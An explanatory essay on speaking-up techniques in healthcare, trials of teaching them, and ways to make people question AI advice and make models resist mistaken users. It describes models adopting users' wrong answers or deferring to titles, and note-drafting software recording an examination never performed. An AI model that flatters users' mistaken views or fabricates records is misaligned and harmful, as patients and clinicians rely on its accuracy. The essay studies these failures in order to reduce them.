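The best-known technique for speaking up comes from aviation, where it was a response to accidents in which co-pilots had failed to challenge a captain's mistakes. AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and Cooper, Caplan and Gaba (2013), in *APSF Workshop Engages Audience in Communication Skills and Drills*, describe the medical version. It works like this:

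1. State the concern in a calm tone, with the observation behind it.
2. If the other person ignores it or the reply does not settle it, state it again more firmly.
3. If that fails too, take it to someone with the authority to intervene, and tell the team. In a cockpit, the challenger may take control instead.

The person who receives the challenge also has a duty to acknowledge it. AHRQ advises using the rule only when someone may be at high risk of harm.

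The two descriptions differ on when to take a concern to someone more senior. Cooper and colleagues say to do so if the second challenge is not acknowledged, whereas AHRQ says to do so if the outcome is still not acceptable. Suppose a consultant replies, "I heard you, and I'm continuing because the scan rules that out." A nurse following Cooper and colleagues can stop there, but one following AHRQ has to call someone else if still worried. AHRQ's version would catch more errors by stubborn seniors but also produce more needless escalations.

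A policy like this should lower c, the personal cost in the cost-benefit rule for speaking, because the nurse is following procedure rather than starting a dispute. It should also raise q, the chance of being heeded, by bringing in a third person. But its effect depends on what the institution does afterwards. Cooper and colleagues describe a nurse who questioned an oncologist's chemotherapy order, was rebuffed and went to the head of the department, who told the oncologist to use the correct protocol. The oncologist then berated her. The department head backed the nurse, and the oncologist was reprimanded and later apologised. Without that support, her colleagues might have learned to keep quiet.

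Trials of teaching the rule have had mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) compares two simulation studies of anaesthetists. In the first, Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants spoke up better after a workshop on the technique. However, they had told participants to expect chances to practise, and had hoped for much higher scores. The second, *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015), was a randomised experiment that found no significant improvement. Only 25% of its participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist. In both studies, participants were less likely to speak up to a circulating nurse, who assists from outside the sterile area. Fear of rank is unlikely to explain this, since anaesthetists usually outrank nurses.

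### Courses and simulations

In a trial by Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), *Challenging authority during an emergency*, residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision performed better in a simulated anaesthetic emergency than residents who had taken general teamwork training. Both groups had some training, so the attention that comes with a course is unlikely to explain the difference. The result doesn't show how long the skill lasts, or whether these residents would also have challenged sound decisions more often.

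A Canadian trial, *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (Violato, Stefura and colleagues, 2024), seems to suggest the opposite. It randomly assigned about half of 52 respiratory therapy students at two schools to an on-screen simulation in which they had to persuade a doctor to change a treatment. All the students then took a class on speaking up. About two weeks after the on-screen exercise, they faced an anaesthetist who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient deteriorated. To succeed, a student had to make three direct, unambiguous challenges.

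Eighteen of the 23 students given the on-screen simulation (78%) succeeded, compared with 19 of the 27 others (70%). In a second exercise some months later, the figures were 9 of 16 and 10 of 18 (both 56%). Violato and colleagues conclude that single interventions "continue to appear to be ineffective". Their trial supports this only weakly, because both groups took the class and the comparison tested only the on-screen simulation. The trial was also small, and its first result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 32.

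Success rates differed far more between the schools than between the two groups. In the first exercise, 19 of 20 students succeeded at one school and 18 of 30 at the other. In the second exercise, the figures were 10 of 12 and 9 of 22. Staff at the more successful school credited an instructor who had practised speaking up with students from the start of the programme, and Violato and colleagues think such a "champion" may be necessary. This is a guess made after the fact, and the schools may have differed in other ways. It is consistent with *The Impact of a 22-Month Multistep Implementation Program on Speaking-Up Behavior*, in which Walther, Schick and colleagues (2022) interpreted earlier programmes as showing that a sustained effort using several methods is needed.

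The second exercise also showed that some students did not notice breaches of sterile technique, a problem that teaching them to speak up would not fix. A doctor inserting a line into an artery wore non-sterile gloves, laid the line on a non-sterile pad, and finally threw it in a bin and took it out again. Of the 34 students, 5 identified the gloves as a breach, 6 the pad and 15 the bin. Some looked straight at the doctor during a breach and could not remember it afterwards, although almost all of them could explain why it was wrong once someone told them. Someone who only counted silent students would have wrongly attributed these lapses to deference.

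A smaller trial tested speaking up about hand hygiene. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting*, had pairs of anaesthesia staff put a mannequin to sleep twice while a doctor working with the researchers broke minor hygiene rules. Nobody spoke up the first time. Between the two rounds, 12 pairs heard a talk about hygiene, and 8 pairs heard the same talk, reflected on what kept them silent and learned a simple way to raise a concern. The second group then spoke up 13% more than the first. The abstract reports no significance test, and with only eight pairs in that group, one pair could account for a difference of that size. Every violation was real, so the trial again measured only correct challenges.

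The same participants had rated their confidence in speaking up at about 5.5 out of 7 from the start, although none of them had spoken up. This is a reason to discount trials that rely on questionnaires. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a review, describes a Swiss trial by Stutz and colleagues that compared simulation with video training for 85 operating-theatre staff. Neither improved psychological safety. The simulation group reported more willingness to speak up, but they may not have done so in practice.

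Hospital records can be misleading too. Among the 14 interventions that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, one course seemed successful because near misses and serious events needing investigation fell, and another because reports of unprofessional behaviour rose. Either change could be a real improvement. But as Edmondson found with drug errors, a change in recorded events may reflect a change in what people report rather than in what happens. Those running a programme should therefore state beforehand which direction would count as failure.

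### Paying people to use their own judgement

With an AI adviser, the obstacle is often the effort of checking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why a sensible person may accept advice they could improve on. Let a be the chance that the AI is right, h the chance that the person would be right alone, e the cost of the effort, r the reward for a correct answer and l the loss for a wrong one. It pays to accept the AI's answer if

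a ≥ h − e / (r + l)

If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing 1p, the last term is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone is then better off, once effort is counted, accepting the answers of an AI that is right 65% of the time, but their employer gets fewer correct answers.

A bonus b for correct answers that people work out themselves changes the condition to

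a ≥ h + (b × h − e) / (r + l)

The distortion disappears when b = e / h, which is 1.25p in this example. A larger bonus creates the opposite distortion. If the basic reward and the bonus are both 3p, a person who is right 60% of the time when working alone earns slightly more by rejecting an AI that is right 85% of the time (0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.6p, against 0.85 × 3 = 2.55p).

The researchers tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose their own. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a flat 3p bonus if they chose it on the second screen. A third earned 3p plus a targeted 6p bonus, available only when the AI's confidence was low.

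| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, all images | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accepted it where the AI does better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI does better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

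Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often, even on images where it was the better judge, yet people became more accurate on those images. Part of the reason may be that some participants chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Answers that matched the AI's after this choice were most common with the flat bonus (45%), followed by the targeted bonus (32%) and standard pay (17%). Copied answers can't be distinguished from matching answers that people reached on their own, so the amount of copying is unknown. But several participants admitted to it, and the fall in acceptance from 51% to 13% overstates how much the bonuses increased independent thinking.

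Holstein and colleagues also report that the targeted bonus raised accuracy, with a p-value below 0.001, but this is hard to believe. The gain was 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people in each group gives a t statistic of about 0.5, and significance requires about 2. The paper reports 5.04, apparently because its weighting treated the data as far more independent observations than 120 people can provide. By the same rough check, the gain on images where people do better than the AI (0.25 standard deviations) is not significant either, while the drop in acceptance easily is. Multiplying accuracy by images finished, to account for speed, gives about 16.3 correct answers per person with standard pay, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one.

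Targeted bonuses remain a promising idea for improving decisions, but there is good evidence only that they change how often people accept advice. Paying for accuracy alone helped only a little in the experiments on saying "I don't know". In a workplace where managers penalise people for overriding AI, a bonus would first have to make up for the penalty.

### An adviser that sometimes declines to answer

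An AI system could also withhold the advice most likely to be wrong. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 questions, but on only 4 of the 10 where it is least confident. If it gives no advice on those 10, a person who follows its advice on the other 90 gets 86 of them right. If the person would get 7 of the 10 right without help, their total rises to 93, from the 90 they would get by following all the system's advice. If the 10 questions are so hard that the person would get only 2 right, the total falls to 88.

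*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested how people respond to advice from an AI that sometimes declines to give it. Its 455 participants made eight financial decisions. One group always received advice. The other was told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, and the AI declined twice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the people who rated their own expertise highest, those whose AI had sometimes declined accepted 53% of this advice, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. Among the remaining participants, the figures were 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

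The researchers chose at random when the AI would stay silent, so the experiment did not test an AI that abstains when it is unsure. The AI's advice was always sound, but each problem had two equally good answers, and when a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other. Accepting the advice therefore often did not improve the answer. The experiment provides little evidence about justified disagreement. Occasional silence could even reduce such disagreement if it persuades confident people to trust the advice they do get, because they may then challenge the adviser less when it is confidently wrong.

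### Judging first, explanations, warnings and practice

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's should at least make disagreements visible, but it doesn't make people stick to their judgement. Everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments committed to an answer first, and most still switched when the robot disagreed. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's opinion first, so they can't show whether committing first helped. Holstein and colleagues cite evidence that people show less brain activity when they turn to AI immediately than when they work alone first, but this is evidence about effort, not accuracy. In the INSEAD experiments, receiving advice later led teams to reason together more but make worse decisions. Recording a judgement first is probably most useful where people know things the system does not, as a nurse at the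 bedside often does.

Explanations can make people more likely to abandon correct answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students did so more often after discussing their answers with a model than after a bare hint. A good explanation should help people reject wrong advice and accept right advice, but fluent arguments for both can fail to do that. The model in these experiments was trying to persuade students, so an explanation that included the weak points in its argument might work better.

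General warnings were not enough to stop people from following bad advice in the drone and student experiments. Information about a particular answer may be more useful. In the image experiment, people on standard pay saw the AI's confidence in each answer. They accepted its answer on 73% of images where it does better than people and 22% of those where it does worse. The confidence rating may not explain this difference, because people could also see the images and every group was shown the rating.

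Practice with deliberately wrong outputs is more promising, though the best evidence is indirect. Students who learned after each discussion that their adviser had been wrong became much harder to mislead. The final advice was also always wrong, so the experiment could not show whether they would have rejected good advice. Doctors in the Pakistani trial were still sometimes misled by AI errors after training in how to evaluate AI output.

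Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026), in *The AI Colleague*, propose adding AI errors to simulations that hospitals already run. In one of their cases, note-drafting software records a normal neurological examination that nobody performed. An intern notices only because a physiotherapist questions the mobility plan based on it. In another, an alert flags possible sepsis in a patient who is sleeping comfortably, and the resident is inclined to dismiss it. The second case matters as much as the first because the alert may be right, and staff who practised only on false alarms could learn to ignore every alarm. Yuh and colleagues also want to apply the two-challenge rule to AI outputs. Since software may have no way to respond to a concern, the second challenge would have to go to a person who can overrule it. They leave the question of whether such training works to future trials.

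### Making a model harder to sway

Developers can train a model to resist mistaken users by giving it the same question with different opinions attached and rewarding the correct answer each time. The examples have to include users who are right, or the model can score well by learning to contradict people. Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 mistaken corrections and 90 of 100 sound ones. One kind of training reduces these numbers to 10 and 85, and another to 10 and 15. Both resulting models would score the same on a test with only mistaken users, although the second rejects most corrections whether or not they are sound.

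Simpler remedies have not fully solved the problem. Safety reminders and instructions to put the law first reduced bad decisions but did not eliminate them. Altering models' internal activations may only have made the models guess.

Another approach is to turn the user's assertion into a question before answering it. "I'm sure this rash is measles, so how long should she be isolated?" becomes "What could be causing this rash, and does she need to be isolated?" The question has to be open, because "Why is this measles?" still assumes the answer. It also has to keep any evidence the user reported, such as white spots inside the patient's cheeks.

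In at least some models, removing the speaker's opinion is likely to help more than removing their credentials. The small models that Wang and colleagues tested often adopted users' wrong answers almost regardless of the expertise the users claimed, so hiding that expertise would have barely reduced the problem. In the medical tests by Mammen and colleagues, however, the speaker's title made a large difference.

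### What hiding rank loses

Hiding a speaker's rank stops a model from giving too much weight to a title, but it also discards evidence. In the earlier example of a model that gives option B a 20% chance of being correct, a physician's support should raise that to 81% and a first-year student's to 33%. Now hide who is speaking, and suppose half the users are physicians, who are right 85% of the time, and half are students, who are right 40% of the time. The average user is right 62.5% of the time, so anyone's support should raise B to

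0.2 × 0.625 / (0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 56%

The model now trusts the physician too little and the student too much.

Hiding a physician's title could lose a weak model a lot of accuracy. Going by Mammen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 8B, hints from a physician who is right 85% of the time would raise its accuracy by 0.85 × 38.1 − 0.15 × 35.6, or about 27 points. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has much less to gain from the physician, so it loses less when the title is hidden.

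One compromise is to have the model answer without seeing the person's title or opinion, then answer again with both, and show the user any change. The user could then see whether a physician, for example, had supplied a new fact or only a title. The second step is unnecessary where rank is hardly evidence of being right, as when checking a manager's arithmetic. Rank must stay visible when an agent checks permissions, because a procurement director may be allowed to approve a purchase that a new employee may not. The agent should get that information from the company's records rather than from what someone types.

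### A plan for one hospital team

Suppose a team like Adam Hart's used one remedy of each kind. A sepsis alert appears for a patient with low blood pressure. Before the screen shows the recommended treatment, the nurse types one line: "Dialysis catheter, fluids may be dangerous." The alert also shows its confidence. When confidence is low, a colleague covers the nurse's other patients for five minutes, which is a targeted incentive that gives the nurse time instead of money.

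The charge nurse orders fluids anyway. The nurse says, "She has a dialysis catheter, and I'm worried the usual volume will end up in her lungs. What makes it safe for her?" When the charge nurse repeats the order, the nurse repeats the concern more firmly, then calls the physician and tells everyone about the call.

The physician types to the hospital's AI assistant, "I'm the attending, and I think she needs the full volume." The software first sends the assistant only the patient's findings and an open question about how to treat her. It then adds the physician's opinion and role, and the screen shows the assistant's answers from before and after the addition.

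| Part of the plan | Evidence for it alone | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Two-challenge rule | Gains in Pian-Smith's study, none in the trial by Raemer and colleagues | Effect on mistaken challenges |
| Nurse's note before the recommendation | Mostly indirect | Whether it improves decisions about alerts |
| Extra time when confidence is low | Holstein and colleagues found that cash reduced acceptance of AI answers | Time instead of cash, and use with clinical staff |
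| Practice with wrong and right alerts | Students with feedback learned to distrust a bad adviser | Whether clinicians would still trust good alerts |
| Question first, opinion and rank later | Opinions and titles can sway models | The two-step display |

The combination is also untested, and its parts could interfere with each other. If the assistant sees the sepsis alert before it answers, its agreement only repeats the alert, as the charge nurse's order did in Hart's case. If each step takes a minute, a patient who has sepsis waits longer for treatment. The team would need a time limit, after which the physician decides with the information available.

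The team could try the plan in 40 simulated cases, 20 where the first order is wrong and 20 where it is right, and compare the results with 40 similar cases under the old routine. If the team corrected 14 of the wrong orders with the plan and 6 under the old routine, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If it also overturned 3 of the right orders with the plan and 1 under the old routine, the numbers would be too small to tell whether the plan had made that mistake more common, and the team would need more cases in which the doctor and the alert were right.
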